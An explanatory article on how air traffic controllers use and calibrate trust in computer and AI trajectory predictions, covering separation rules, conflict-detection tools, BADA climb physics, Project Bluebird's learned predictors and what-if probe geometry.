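# Air traffic controllers' trust in AI trajectory predictions

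## How controllers keep aircraft apart and what predictions are for

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in order. Controllers have to look ahead, because an airliner at cruising speed covers about eight nautical miles (15 kilometres) a minute. If they waited until two aircraft were close, they would have almost no time to act. For decades, computers have helped by producing trajectory predictions, which forecast an aircraft's position, altitude and speed over the coming minutes. Some newer predictors learn partly from records of past flights, and researchers are testing AI systems that also propose instructions. Every predictor is wrong some of the time. A controller who believes a bad forecast may let two aircraft come too close, while one who disbelieves a good forecast gives pilots unnecessary detours. It therefore matters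 whether controllers trust these tools about as much as the tools deserve, and that depends first on what they use the predictions for.

### The sector and its two controllers

En route controllers, also called area controllers, handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Their centres divide the sky into sectors, three-dimensional blocks of airspace with their own routes and traffic patterns. According to NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, learning to work a single sector without an instructor can take up to a year, and controllers generally qualify on two. Much of a controller's knowledge of where aircraft will go is therefore specific to particular sectors. The London centre has 32 basic sectors, which supervisors merge or split as traffic changes, so between 5 and 15 are usually in operation, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin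 of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026).

Two controllers often share a sector. The tactical controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions, such as to climb to a given level or fly a given heading. The planner works mostly by telephone, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary, and looks for problems before the aircraft arrive. *Executive and Planner Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, calls the tactical controller the "executive", but the two normally have equal authority, unlike a captain and a co-pilot. Each tries to catch the other's mistakes.

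A heading is the compass direction in which an aircraft points, and steering an aircraft by assigning headings is called vectoring. Cruising altitudes are given as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so FL 320 is roughly 32,000 feet. All pilots at these altitudes set their altimeters to the same standard pressure, which makes their flight levels comparable even when they differ slightly from true height.

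The separation minimum is the smallest distance that the rules permit between two aircraft. NATS (2015) gives it as 1,000 feet vertically or five nautical miles horizontally. Only one of the two is required, so an aircraft may cross directly above another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart. The minimum varies with the airspace. Above 29,000 feet, Airservices Australia, that country's air traffic control provider, doubles the vertical figure to 2,000 feet, except in the reduced-minima airspace where most airliners cruise. Two aircraft flying head-on at 500 knots each (a knot is one nautical mile per hour) would close a five-mile gap in 18 seconds.

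A conflict is a predicted situation in which two aircraft would come closer than the minimum separation. If they actually come that close, controllers call it a loss of separation.

### One flight through a sector

A tactical controller repeatedly scans, plans and acts. According to SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, controllers usually look at each aircraft for a second or two and try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. When two aircraft look as if they might come too close, the controller estimates how close they will get and compares that distance with the separation minimum plus a small buffer for uncertainty. If the distance is too small, the controller can change an aircraft's level, heading, speed, or rate of climb or descent, or give it a short cut.

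SKYbrary illustrates how two controllers share this work with the example of flight IVB995, which will enter the sector at FL 320 and leave at a point named FIREX. Its crew would like to climb to FL 400. Before the flight arrives and before anyone has spoken to the pilot, the planner predicts two conflicts. ABC123 is already cruising at FL 400 and will also leave at FIREX, so the planner sets an exit level of FL 380 for IVB995. DJK0905 will cross the route at FL 360, so the planner advises the tactical controller to stop IVB995's climb at FL 340 for the time being.

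IVB995 calls in and the tactical controller clears it to FL 340. A few minutes later the controller notices that it is climbing fast and considers whether it could get above DJK0905 before their paths cross. If it has just reached FL 340, it must gain another 3,000 feet to reach FL 370, the lowest level that clears the other aircraft from above. That takes two minutes at 1,500 feet a minute and three minutes at 1,000. In the extra minute the aircraft flies about eight miles, which is more than the minimum horizontal separation, so a modest error in the estimated climb rate can ruin a good plan. The two controllers think the climb will work, but the tactical controller asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep up the rate before clearing it to FL 380.

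In the last part of the flight, the tactical controller sees that the routes of IVB995 and DJK0905 separate after FIREX and asks the planner to arrange a short cut with the next sector. This time the controller waits, giving IVB995 the short cut only once it has climbed above DJK0905 and clearing it to FL 400 only once it is safely apart from ABC123. Controllers tend to wait and observe like this when a prediction does not seem good enough to act on. Waiting keeps the aircraft longer at a lower level, where jets generally burn more fuel, and gives the controller one more thing to remember.

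Conflicts can be hard to judge even when both aircraft are in level flight. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives the example of two aircraft heading for the same crossing point. PRE0405 is 100 miles away at 400 knots and will get there in 15 minutes. At equal speeds, REK0365 would then be 20 miles behind, but it is 60 knots faster and gains a mile a minute. That leaves a gap of five miles, which keeps shrinking after the crossing, so the controller has to act. If REK0365 were only 50 knots faster, the gap at the crossing would be 7.5 miles and the case for acting straight away would be much weaker. Wind can easily add or remove ten knots. SKYbrary lists strong winds among the reasons controllers miss conflicts, since they can make a Boeing 737 move faster over the ground than an Airbus A380.

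When an aircraft climbs or descends through many levels, controllers must make further checks at each one, and the aircraft's ground speed changes on the way. Experienced controllers still often make reasonable estimates. But the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation by an American scientific advisory body, lists extrapolating complicated trajectories and noticing rare, unexpected events among the things controllers do poorly. According to the report, they are strong at solving problems once they have accurate information. This is the basic argument for having a computer make the forecasts and a person make the decisions.

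### Three kinds of tool

The short-term conflict alert is a last warning to the controller that two aircraft are about to breach the separation minimum. It projects aircraft forward from their radar positions, usually along their present tracks. Its look-ahead time, or how far into the future it predicts, is one or two minutes. By then either a plan to separate the aircraft has failed or nobody made one, and the controller is expected to assess the alert at once. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's public-private partnership for air traffic research, describes a trade-off in designing the software, which must limit false alerts but still catch every real conflict in time. This is hardest near airports, where the minima are smaller and aircraft turn more often.

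Medium-term conflict detection helps controllers plan by predicting conflicts up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead. It needs each aircraft's intended route, which it takes from flight plans and from the clearances that controllers have typed in. It can therefore allow for a turn that is still ten minutes away, but it depends on someone keeping the entries up to date. When aircraft weave around storms and a busy controller does not enter each new route, the software computes conflicts from routes the aircraft are no longer following.

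The what-if probe predicts how traffic would move if the controller gave a clearance they are considering. In the example above, the controller could have entered FL 380 for IVB995 and seen whether the new climb conflicted with any other aircraft before speaking to the pilot. The probe can look as far ahead as its underlying predictor, which reaches 18 minutes in the NATS system iFACTS. It differs from the other tools in purpose, since it checks an alternative that may never be used rather than the current plan, which medium-term detection checks.

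Some centres also have a tactical controller tool, which looks around five to eight minutes ahead and sits between the alert and medium-term detection. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* states that when the tool shows no warning, the controller can be assured that no potential conflict exists. It also warns against over-reliance, because versions that work from radar alone are not reliable for climbing or descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. These two pieces of advice cannot both hold for the same aircraft, so the controller needs to know which one applies.

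The same entry describes how precise tools can also, less obviously, reduce the margin between aircraft. Controllers who work out a crossing in their heads round towards the worst case and add a margin. With a precise tool, they can issue smaller turns, or none, so aircraft pass closer to the minimum separation. This makes flights more efficient but leaves less room if a pilot deviates from the clearance or the prediction is wrong.

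### Predicting, detecting and recommending

These tools all start from a predicted path, but they give controllers different outputs. A predicted path, such as IVB995 passing FL 370 in two minutes, can be wrong by a little or a lot. A conflict detector compares two paths and applies a threshold to give a yes or no, so its errors are missed conflicts and false alerts. A two-mile path error is harmless when two aircraft are forecast to pass 30 miles apart, but it may change the answer when they are forecast to pass six miles apart. A tool may therefore predict paths fairly well on average and still give poor warnings about the pairs that controllers worry about.

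A recommended clearance, such as a ten-degree right turn for one aircraft, is another kind of output, because there is seldom one correct answer. According to SKYbrary, there is no universal solution to a conflict. The choice depends on the geometry, the wind and the types of aircraft, among other things. Even when the advice would keep the aircraft apart, a controller may reject it because a change of level suits the next sector better. Such a rejection is not evidence that the controller doubts the forecast behind the advice.

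In 1998 the National Research Council similarly distinguished automation that gathers and transforms information, such as by computing the time until two aircraft meet, from automation that selects actions. It rated the second kind on a ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer offers no help, at step 4 it suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at step 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. The council wanted uncertain and risky decisions kept low on the scale. Its example was a clearance that the computer sends to an aircraft, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

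A controller could sensibly accept a tool's predicted paths, double-check its alerts and ignore its advice, so an experiment in which people learn to trust an alert does not settle how they would treat a recommendation, even from the same software. Trials that test a whole toolset at once also make it hard to tell which tool helped. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* reports simulations and a shadow-mode trial, in which the software runs alongside real operations without directing them. Controllers had medium-term conflict detection, a what-if probe and a "what-else" function for finding alternatives, all switched on together. They had a better picture of the traffic and aircraft kept larger margins, but these gains are hard to attribute to any one tool.

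### Where AI stands in late 2026

In September 2026, the United States began using AI in daily air traffic operations, to plan traffic flows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the software SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, and bought it from the Boston company Air Space Intelligence. Its users are traffic managers, who match the number of flights to what airports and sectors can handle. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes planning hours, days and weeks ahead from 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing.

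FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. Local managers then decide whether to act (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). Controllers remain responsible for separation, according to both the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), and the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. SMART is meant to identify "conflicts", but the fact sheet uses the word loosely, for clashes between schedules, weather and capacity rather than for two aircraft on course to pass within five miles of each other.

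SMART began with flights at three Washington-area airports, and on 10 November the FAA announced its expansion to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. The agency said the tool had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Those figures don't measure how often the forecasts were right. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked for a pause in the Washington rollout and for an account of the safety testing and staff training. Pope notes that the November announcement did not address those questions. The controllers' union says in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the system.

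Project Bluebird is a UK research project aimed at the tactical controller's own job. NATS runs it with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The partners have built a digital twin of London's en route airspace, a simulation that draws on real traffic data, and use it to develop AI agents that choose clearances. Stuff describes a future in which such agents would recommend clearances and the tactical controller would judge each one. The project also includes interviews with controllers about trust and work on better trajectory predictions.

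Pepper and colleagues report two rounds of trials of rule-based and optimisation-based agents, in January and August 2025, on a copy of the course that NATS uses to assess its trainees. Trainees typically reach that assessment after five months of full-time instruction. Each agent did three half-hour runs. Assessors rated a rule-based agent unsatisfactory on all four competencies in January and satisfactory on three of them in August, which was close to a pass. The results are weak evidence about agents that learn by trial and error, which the project is also developing, because the trials didn't include any. Pepper and colleagues describe certified use in live operations as "a significant long-term challenge".

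The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further in combining the work of people and software, though only in simulation. Its Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) does more than give advice: it carries out selected tasks by itself and coordinates with the human controller over who does what. The mixed teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector, according to DLR's figures in Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. This result measures capacity, and a team could reach it whether the controller checked DIRC's work at the right moments or hardly checked it and met no serious error during the runs.

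## How one aircraft's path is predicted and why it goes wrong

Medium-term conflict detection and the what-if probe both start by predicting each aircraft's path separately. In level flight this is fairly simple, because the aircraft's position depends mainly on its route, its airspeed and the wind. In a climb or descent, the software must also predict how fast the aircraft will gain or lose height. The standard tool for this is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), an aircraft performance model that EUROCONTROL, Europe's intergovernmental air traffic organisation, has maintained since the early 1990s with help from manufacturers and airlines.

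Nuić and Mouillet (2023), in *BADA aircraft performance data for ATC systems*, report that BADA has more than 1,000 users in over 50 countries. BADA 3, the version in general use, has specific data for more than 250 aircraft types. For about 1,700 others, it uses data from the most similar of these types, such as the 777-300ER's data for the Boeing 777-8. EUROCONTROL updates the data but has not changed the formulas since 2010, so that control centres can avoid costly software changes.

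### The rate-of-climb equation

BADA keeps accounts of energy. The engines supply power, drag uses up part of it, and the rest can lift the aircraft or speed it up. Nuic (2010), in *User Manual for the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA) Revision 3.8*, gives the equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

rate of climb = [(T − ΔT) / T] × [(Thr − D) × V / (m × g)] × f(M)

- Thr is the engines' thrust and D is the drag, both in newtons. The difference is the force left over.
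- V is the true airspeed, meaning the speed through the surrounding air. Force times speed is power.
- m is the aircraft's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Dividing the spare power by the weight turns it into a vertical speed.
- f(M) is the energy share factor, the share of the spare power that goes into height instead of speed. It depends on the Mach number M, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound.
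- T is the air temperature in kelvin and ΔT is its departure from a standard atmosphere. Flight levels lie further apart in warm air, so this term converts real feet into the feet that altimeters count.

The same equation covers descents. With the engines idling, drag exceeds thrust and the answer is negative.

The energy share factor matters because jets usually climb at a constant calibrated airspeed (roughly what the cockpit instrument shows) and then, higher up, at a constant Mach number. As the air thins, an aircraft holding its calibrated airspeed must keep speeding up through the air, which takes power away from the climb. At Mach 0.6 the factor is 0.85. Below about 36,000 feet, an aircraft holding a constant Mach number slows down as it climbs, because the speed of sound falls as the air gets colder. The lost speed becomes height, and at Mach 0.8 the factor is 1.09.

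An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how sensitive the predicted climb is to small errors in the inputs. Suppose a Boeing 737-800 weighs 65 tonnes and is climbing through 20,000 feet at Mach 0.6, or 190 metres a second. Its engines give 80,000 newtons of thrust, and drag is 40,000 newtons. At standard temperature, the equation gives a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. If the aircraft actually weighs 70 tonnes and the crew have set 10% less thrust, the rate of climb drops to just under 1,500 feet a minute. The climb rate depends on the difference between thrust and drag, and even if drag stays the same, 10% less thrust reduces that difference by a fifth, to 32,000 newtons.

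If an aircraft at FL 200 is predicted to climb at a constant 2,000 feet per minute but climbs at 1,500, the forecast puts it at FL 280 after four minutes, when it has only reached FL 260. This 2,000-foot error is twice the vertical separation minimum. If another aircraft is crossing at FL 260, the controller sees a predicted gap of 2,000 feet between two aircraft that will be at the same height.

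### Inputs that controllers' computers lack

Airlines know what their aircraft weigh, but air traffic control does not routinely receive mass or planned speeds, which can be commercially sensitive (Pepper and Thomas, 2023, *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data*). Predictors therefore use a typical mass for the aircraft type. The actual mass can differ greatly. Nuić and Mouillet, for example, illustrate BADA with climbs of an Airbus A340 at weights from 150 to 255 tonnes. The thrust setting and the speed schedule, including the height at which the aircraft switches to constant Mach, depend on the airline and the crew.

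Wind forecasts are also imperfect, and pilots vary in how long they take to begin a manoeuvre. In *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy chose wind, aircraft speed and pilots' reaction delays as the core uncertainties in their conflict detector, which is meant to predict conflicts 5 to 20 minutes ahead.

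These errors grow differently. A climb rate that is wrong by 500 feet a minute adds 500 feet of error every minute until the aircraft levels off. If the pilot starts a 2,000-feet-a-minute climb 15 seconds late, the aircraft stays 500 feet below its predicted height throughout the climb. An unforecast headwind of ten knots has little effect on the aircraft's height at a given time, but after 20 minutes it puts it more than three miles short of its predicted position.

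According to Nuić and Mouillet, errors in inputs such as weight are typically much larger than errors in BADA itself. In their supporting graphs, which show climbs with known weight and speed, BADA follows the reference data closely. They add that BADA gives only an aircraft's performance at a given moment, such as its current rate of climb. Each control centre's software has to turn this into a path, using its own weather data and simplifications. EUROCONTROL's licence allows BADA in controllers' decision-support tools but forbids it in safety-critical systems.

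Better weights would help most in climbs. In *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) used BADA to simulate 737-800 descents across the full range of masses it allows, and real descents still varied more than the simulated ones. Pilots try to descend with the engines idling and without using the speed brakes, but airline procedures and the local airspace affect how fast they fly and how steeply they descend. BADA assumes generic procedures worldwide. For the aircraft in the study, it generally predicted too high a speed and too short a descent.

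### Learning from past flights

One remedy is to replace the physics with a neural network trained on recorded tracks. The network can fit the data well, but its predicted paths may not be physically possible, especially in situations unlike its training data. For example, it may predict that a descending aircraft will briefly climb. It is also poorly suited to busy en route airspace, where an aircraft's next move often depends on a clearance the controller has not yet given.

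Project Bluebird's researchers kept BADA's equation but changed its inputs. They start from radar records in which aircraft report their altitude, airspeed and vertical speed about every six seconds. The records do not include thrust or drag, so the researchers use the equation to work backwards to the thrust (for a climb) or drag (for a descent) that would have produced the observed flight. The result differs from the true force because it also compensates for any errors in BADA's values for the aircraft's mass and other inputs.

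Each past flight then yields two curves, one for speed and one for thrust or drag, both plotted against height. A statistical method called functional principal component analysis compresses them. It describes every curve as the average for that aircraft type plus a few standard shapes, each multiplied by a weight:

drag at height h = average drag at h + w₁ × shape₁ at h + w₂ × shape₂ at h + …

Only the weights differ from one flight to another, and the researchers fit a probability distribution to the weights of thousands of flights. To predict a path, the program draws a set of weights at random from that distribution, rebuilds the curves and puts them into BADA's equation. Each draw produces one plausible path. In the descent study, each path took about five milliseconds to generate on a laptop, and the program discarded and redrew roughly 7% of the samples because their speed or drag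 fell outside the range seen in real flights.

The compression smooths out some real behaviour because Hodgkin and colleagues kept only enough shapes to account for 80% of the variation. A few 737-800s descended slowly at a nearly steady rate and then steepened, but none of the generated descents did this. The Dash 8, a turboprop, often holds one steady rate and then switches to a steeper one, whereas the generated paths curve.

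*Context-Aware Generative Models for Prediction of Aircraft Ground Tracks* (2023) presents a companion model that predicts the path over the ground rather than height and speed. It was trained on filed routes and past traffic through one of the UK's busiest sectors. Because controllers had steered that traffic, the model also learns their habitual instructions. The model was tested on how well it reproduced the overall flow of traffic, which is a less demanding test than predicting each flight correctly.

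### How close the Bluebird predictions come

Pepper and colleagues tested the predictor in their digital twin on descending 737-800s. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in London's en route airspace, and descent is its hardest phase of flight to predict. They took a week of traffic beginning on 1 July 2019, started each simulation from the aircraft's real positions, routes and clearances, and compared the results with what the aircraft actually did. For this test, the predictor gave only its most likely path. Its average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and its average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0.

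That is a clear improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would still put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its forecast height. The wind data were also better than a live system would have, because they came from a reconstruction that meteorologists make afterwards by combining observations with a weather model. Both predictors used these data, so they affect the size of the errors more than the comparison between the predictors.

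The researchers separately tested whether the random samples vary as much as real flights do, as they should, by comparing how long generated and real 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.158, which means that the shares of generated and real flights that had finished descending by any given time never differed by more than about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds, which is how much the generated times would have to shift, on average, to match the real ones.

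Pepper and colleagues concede that such distances are difficult to interpret, and no regulator has yet set a threshold for them. The distances also describe the whole population, so a generator could reproduce the spread of all 737-800 descents perfectly without indicating whether the next aircraft will be fast or slow.

### Prediction intervals

Most operational tools compute one path and put a cautious margin around it. A probabilistic predictor can calculate the margin from data. It could generate 1,000 climbs, discard the 25 fastest and the 25 slowest, and report the remaining range as a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the real aircraft 95 times in 100.

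Pepper and Thomas calculate prediction intervals without sampling. They find the strongest and weakest thrust at each height among the most probable 95% of thrust curves, then run BADA once with each. They trained and tested the method on climbs between FL 150 and FL 325, drawn from a set of 707,236 UK flights in the summer of 2019. The intervals contained 97.2% of the test data on average across 26 aircraft types, and at least 96% for every type. The intervals were slightly too cautious, because they contained more than the intended 95%. This comparison is a basic check of forecast calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

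Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from zero to an hour would contain the duration of every climb. But a wide interval makes a conflict detector reserve more sky for each aircraft, which leads to more false alerts. To narrow the interval safely, the predictor needs to use what is known about the particular flight.

Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, did this for climbs. In a sample of 50 real 737-800 climbs, the time taken to reach FL 300 had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds, compared with a BADA climb lasting 499 seconds. They then looked for facts that would help to predict each climb. For the 737-800's speed, the wind along the track and the airline mattered most. For thrust, the destination and route were the most useful facts apart from the height of the climb itself. They partly substitute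 for the missing mass because they affect how much fuel an aircraft carries, and so how heavy it is.

The researchers gave 14 such facts to two kinds of learned model and compared them with a version that ignored the context. Averaged over ten aircraft types, forecasts improved by 20% to 22.5%, and the 95% intervals are visibly narrower in the example climbs they plot. Climb time forecasts improved by roughly a quarter, but airspeed forecasts got worse for the Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop with only 360 flights in the data. The study also looked up the wind along the path each aircraft actually flew. A live system would first have to make a rough forecast of the path to look up the wind.

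An interval that is right for an aircraft type as a whole can still be wrong for some of its flights. For example, if heavily loaded aircraft made up 5% of a type's climbs, a 95% interval could miss all of them and still cover 95% of the type's climbs.

### Updating the forecast during the flight

Once an aircraft has begun to climb, its radar returns show how it is performing. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) uses these returns to correct the forecast during the flight. The correction requires many trial predictions, so the paper first replaces BADA with a faster surrogate model. The surrogate calculates an aircraft's height and true airspeed six seconds ahead by multiplying the current values by fixed numbers and adding constants. Six numbers describe a whole climb or descent, and the surrogate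 runs 6.7 times faster than BADA on average. The researchers fit one set of six numbers to each past flight in their training data, which gives them a library of ways in which an A320, for example, may climb.

The updating method is a particle filter. Each particle is one candidate, consisting of a set of six numbers and an estimate of the aircraft's current height and speed.

1. It draws up to 400 candidates from the library for that aircraft type and gives them equal weight.
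2. Each candidate predicts the next radar return, six seconds ahead.
3. When the return arrives, candidates that came close gain weight and the others lose it.
4. When too few candidates hold most of the weight, the filter makes fresh copies of the successful ones and drops the failures. It also varies the candidates' numbers slightly at each step, so that they are not limited to exact repeats of past flights.
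5. Candidates drawn according to their weights run forward to the end of the climb or descent. Their average is the forecast and their spread gives an interval.

The filter restarts if its airspeed estimate drifts more than five knots from the observed value. This drift can happen when the crew change how they descend.

The evidence takes time to build up. Two candidates climbing at 2,000 and 1,500 feet a minute are only 50 feet apart after one radar return, less than the 100 feet the researchers assumed for measurement error in height. After a minute they are 500 feet apart. The method also gets little evidence while an aircraft is in level flight, so it is less help with a what-if probe of a climb that has not begun.

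Pepper and colleagues tested the filter on six days of UK traffic from September 2019, with eight aircraft types. Its predictions of when aircraft would reach the top of their climb were off by 5.2 seconds on average, and its predictions for the bottom of their descent by 6.6 seconds. They compared it with a simple predictor that smooths the radar data with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, and assumes that the aircraft will keep its present speed and vertical rate. The simple predictor was off by 9.7 seconds in climbs and 18.6 in descents. The headline improvements of 46.3% and 64.7% are relative to this predictor.

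For descents, though, plain BADA did better than the Kalman method when it was restarted from the aircraft's latest height at each radar return. Its error was 9.9 seconds, and the particle filter's was about 34% lower. The study also reports errors in distance, but they are hard to believe, and the time errors are a safer guide. For restarted BADA in climbs, it gives a distance error of 43 nautical miles and a time error of under 13 seconds, but a jet needs over five minutes to fly that far. The researchers plotted intervals for a few flights but left it to later work to test whether the intervals contain the right share of outcomes.

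### Why one accuracy figure misleads

A predictor's error depends heavily on the aircraft and on the point in the flight. Pepper and Thomas report that their learned climb model predicts arrival times with 26.7% less error on average than BADA. Their results for four of the 26 aircraft types show how the error varies. The figures are errors, in seconds, in the predicted time of reaching each level.

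| Aircraft | BADA, FL 250 | Learned model, FL 250 | BADA, FL 325 | Learned model, FL 325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-800 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 17.8 |
| Airbus A320 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 12.2 |
| Embraer 190 | 19.4 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 24.1 |
| Airbus A330-300 | 128.8 | 4.1 | 265.3 | 13.2 |

For the 737-800, BADA is more accurate than the learned model halfway up but less accurate near the top. The reverse is true for the Embraer 190. For the A330-300, the learned model is much more accurate at both levels, by more than four minutes at the higher one.

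These figures must also be errors in the average. Individual 737-800 climbs vary by most of a minute, so no method that gives every flight the same forecast could be within 1.5 seconds of each. BADA was within 1.5 seconds of the mean arrival time of the whole group. The descent study seems to measure error in the same way. Hodgkin and colleagues report that BADA was wrong by 166 seconds about the time to the bottom of descent and their three learned models by 16 to 23 seconds. They also report that one of those models had an error of 0 feet a minute in the 737-800's descent rate at the height where crews switch between constant Mach and constant calibrated airspeed, which is possible for a group average but not for single flights.

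The digital twin's error of 566 feet a minute for the same aircraft comes from following individual flights through real traffic, with all the clearances controllers gave. The descent study had removed flights under such constraints as far as it could. Controllers separate individual aircraft, so the digital twin's result is much closer to what they would experience. Someone who read only the descent study's result would think the problem of predicting descents was solved.

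Which method is more accurate also depends on the aircraft type. In the 2026 tests, the particle filter had an error of 6.4 seconds on descending A320s, compared with 20.4 for the Kalman method. It did worse than the Kalman method on two turboprops, with errors of 9.0 seconds against 7.1 on the Dash 8 and 10.3 against 6.5 on the PC-12. Turboprops often descend at a fixed rate, as the simpler Kalman method assumes. The particle filter was also slightly less accurate on climbing Boeing 787-10s, for which its library held only 61 past climbs.

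Look-ahead time may matter most. When Pepper and colleagues ran BADA once at the start of each climb, without updating the forecast, its predicted time for reaching the top of the climb was wrong by an average of 96 seconds. When they restarted it from every new radar return, the average error fell to 12.7 seconds, although the assumptions about mass, thrust and speed were the same. Most of those later forecasts had less of the climb left to predict, and the last were made moments before the aircraft levelled off. The particle filter's average error of 5.2 seconds covers the same mixture of early and late forecasts. A controller deciding whether to let an aircraft climb through another's level needs the forecast made at the start, and its error is likely to be much larger.

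## Testing a hypothetical turn or climb against the surrounding traffic

The what-if probe depends on early forecasts because it tests clearances that no pilot has received yet. It also combines forecasts for several aircraft, so an error in any of them can change its result.

### From trial clearance to display

Suppose a controller has 20 aircraft on the screen and wants to know whether turning one of them, A, 15 degrees to the right would take it safely past the rest.

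1. The controller enters the turn as a trial clearance. The software keeps it apart from the real clearances, so nothing goes to the pilot and the current plan stays in place.
2. The software predicts A's path again as if the pilot had received the instruction. It has to assume how soon the pilot will start the turn. For a climb it would also have to predict the rate, with all the errors that brings.
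3. It needs paths for the other 19 aircraft too, based on their latest real clearances. It can usually reuse predictions it has already made.
4. It computes how close A will come to each of the others. That makes 19 pairs, whereas checking every aircraft against every other would take 190.
5. The display shows any conflicts, and the controller gives the clearance, changes it or drops it.

For two aircraft flying straight at constant speeds, the fourth step takes two lines of arithmetic:

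time of closest approach: t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

closest distance = |r + v × t|

Here r is the other aircraft's position relative to A, and v is its velocity relative to A. The dot means multiplying the eastward parts of r and v, multiplying their northward parts, and adding the results. A negative t means the aircraft are already moving apart. If either path bends, the software can instead step along both paths a few seconds at a time and check the distance at each step.

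Someone also has to decide what the software should assume about later clearances. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Agent Mallard, a design for an AI agent that would choose clearances, built on Project Bluebird's digital twin. For each clearance it considers, Mallard simulates 15 minutes of flight with no further instructions, so that there is a safe margin if the controller and the pilot lose radio contact. The simulations include aircraft expected to enter the sector as well as those already in it, and they randomly vary aircraft performance and the weather.

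### An interim tool still in service

iFACTS, which NATS developed with the software company Praxis, put a what-if probe in front of London's en route controllers. The name stands for "interim future area control tools support". When NATS demonstrated it, Flight International reported that it would enter service in the winter of 2008–9. NATS (2017) gives the actual year as 2011.

The software projects each aircraft's flight-plan path up to 18 minutes ahead and updates it whenever a controller gives a new clearance. To allow this, the centre replaced its paper flight strips with electronic ones, in which controllers record their clearances. The version NATS demonstrated had no two-way data link with the aircraft's onboard computers, so it could not retrieve the aircraft's own planned speeds or climb.

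A controller about to change an aircraft's level could click to see a graphic of any potential conflicts, according to Flight International. Paul Reid, the centre's general manager and a former controller, expected controllers to make decisions as they always had and then check them with the tool. This order gives controllers their own answer to compare with the software's. If they looked at the display first, they would have less reason to question it when it was wrong.

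In its 2017 announcement, NATS credited iFACTS with raising capacity by 40% in some sectors. It also hired the engineering company Altran to develop a successor, FourSight, for its centres at Swanwick, in southern England, and Prestwick, in Scotland. iFACTS was then used only in London Area Control, at Swanwick.

The replacement has been slow to arrive. EUROCONTROL's *LSSIP Year 2025 for United Kingdom*, a progress report from May 2026, still describes iFACTS as the tool that NATS's area controllers use. Military controllers at Swanwick have no medium-term conflict detection, and they expect to get FourSight no earlier than 2030. FourSight comes with a new control-room system called iTEC. DfT's *NATS prioritisation* (2025), a letter from Britain's Department for Transport, schedules iTEC for Scottish upper airspace in 2029 and for London's from 2036. Unless something else replaces iFACTS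 first, the interim tool will by then have served London for about 25 years.

Controllers in Scotland may get two medium-term conflict detection tools at once. Egis' *NATS (En Route) PLC SIP26 CAPEX Independent Reviewer Report* (2026), a consultancy's review for the aviation regulator, describes a plan to install FourSight alongside another such tool and let NATS switch between them. Egis criticises NATS for explaining the plan inconsistently, since an earlier account had the existing tools being installed first and FourSight later. Two tools with different predictors could predict different outcomes for the same climb, so experience with one would be an imperfect guide to the other.

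### A turn to pass behind another aircraft

In this invented example, distances are in nautical miles. Aircraft A starts at (0, 0) and flies east. Aircraft B starts at (40, −40), 40 miles east and 40 miles south of A, and flies north. Both fly at 480 knots, or eight miles a minute, at the same flight level. If nobody intervenes, they meet at (40, 0) after five minutes.

The controller first tries turning A ten degrees to the right, to pass behind B. The closest distance would be 4.93 miles, just short of the five-mile minimum. A 15-degree turn would increase it to 7.4 miles. With that turn, A's velocity is 7.73 miles a minute eastward and 2.07 southward, so B's velocity relative to A is (−7.73, 10.07). By the formula, the closest approach is at 4.42 minutes, when B is 5.86 miles east and 4.49 miles north of A, or 7.4 miles away by Pythagoras' theorem.

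Because the two aircraft were on course to collide at equal speeds, there is a short cut:

closest distance = distance apart when the turn begins × sin(half the angle of the turn)

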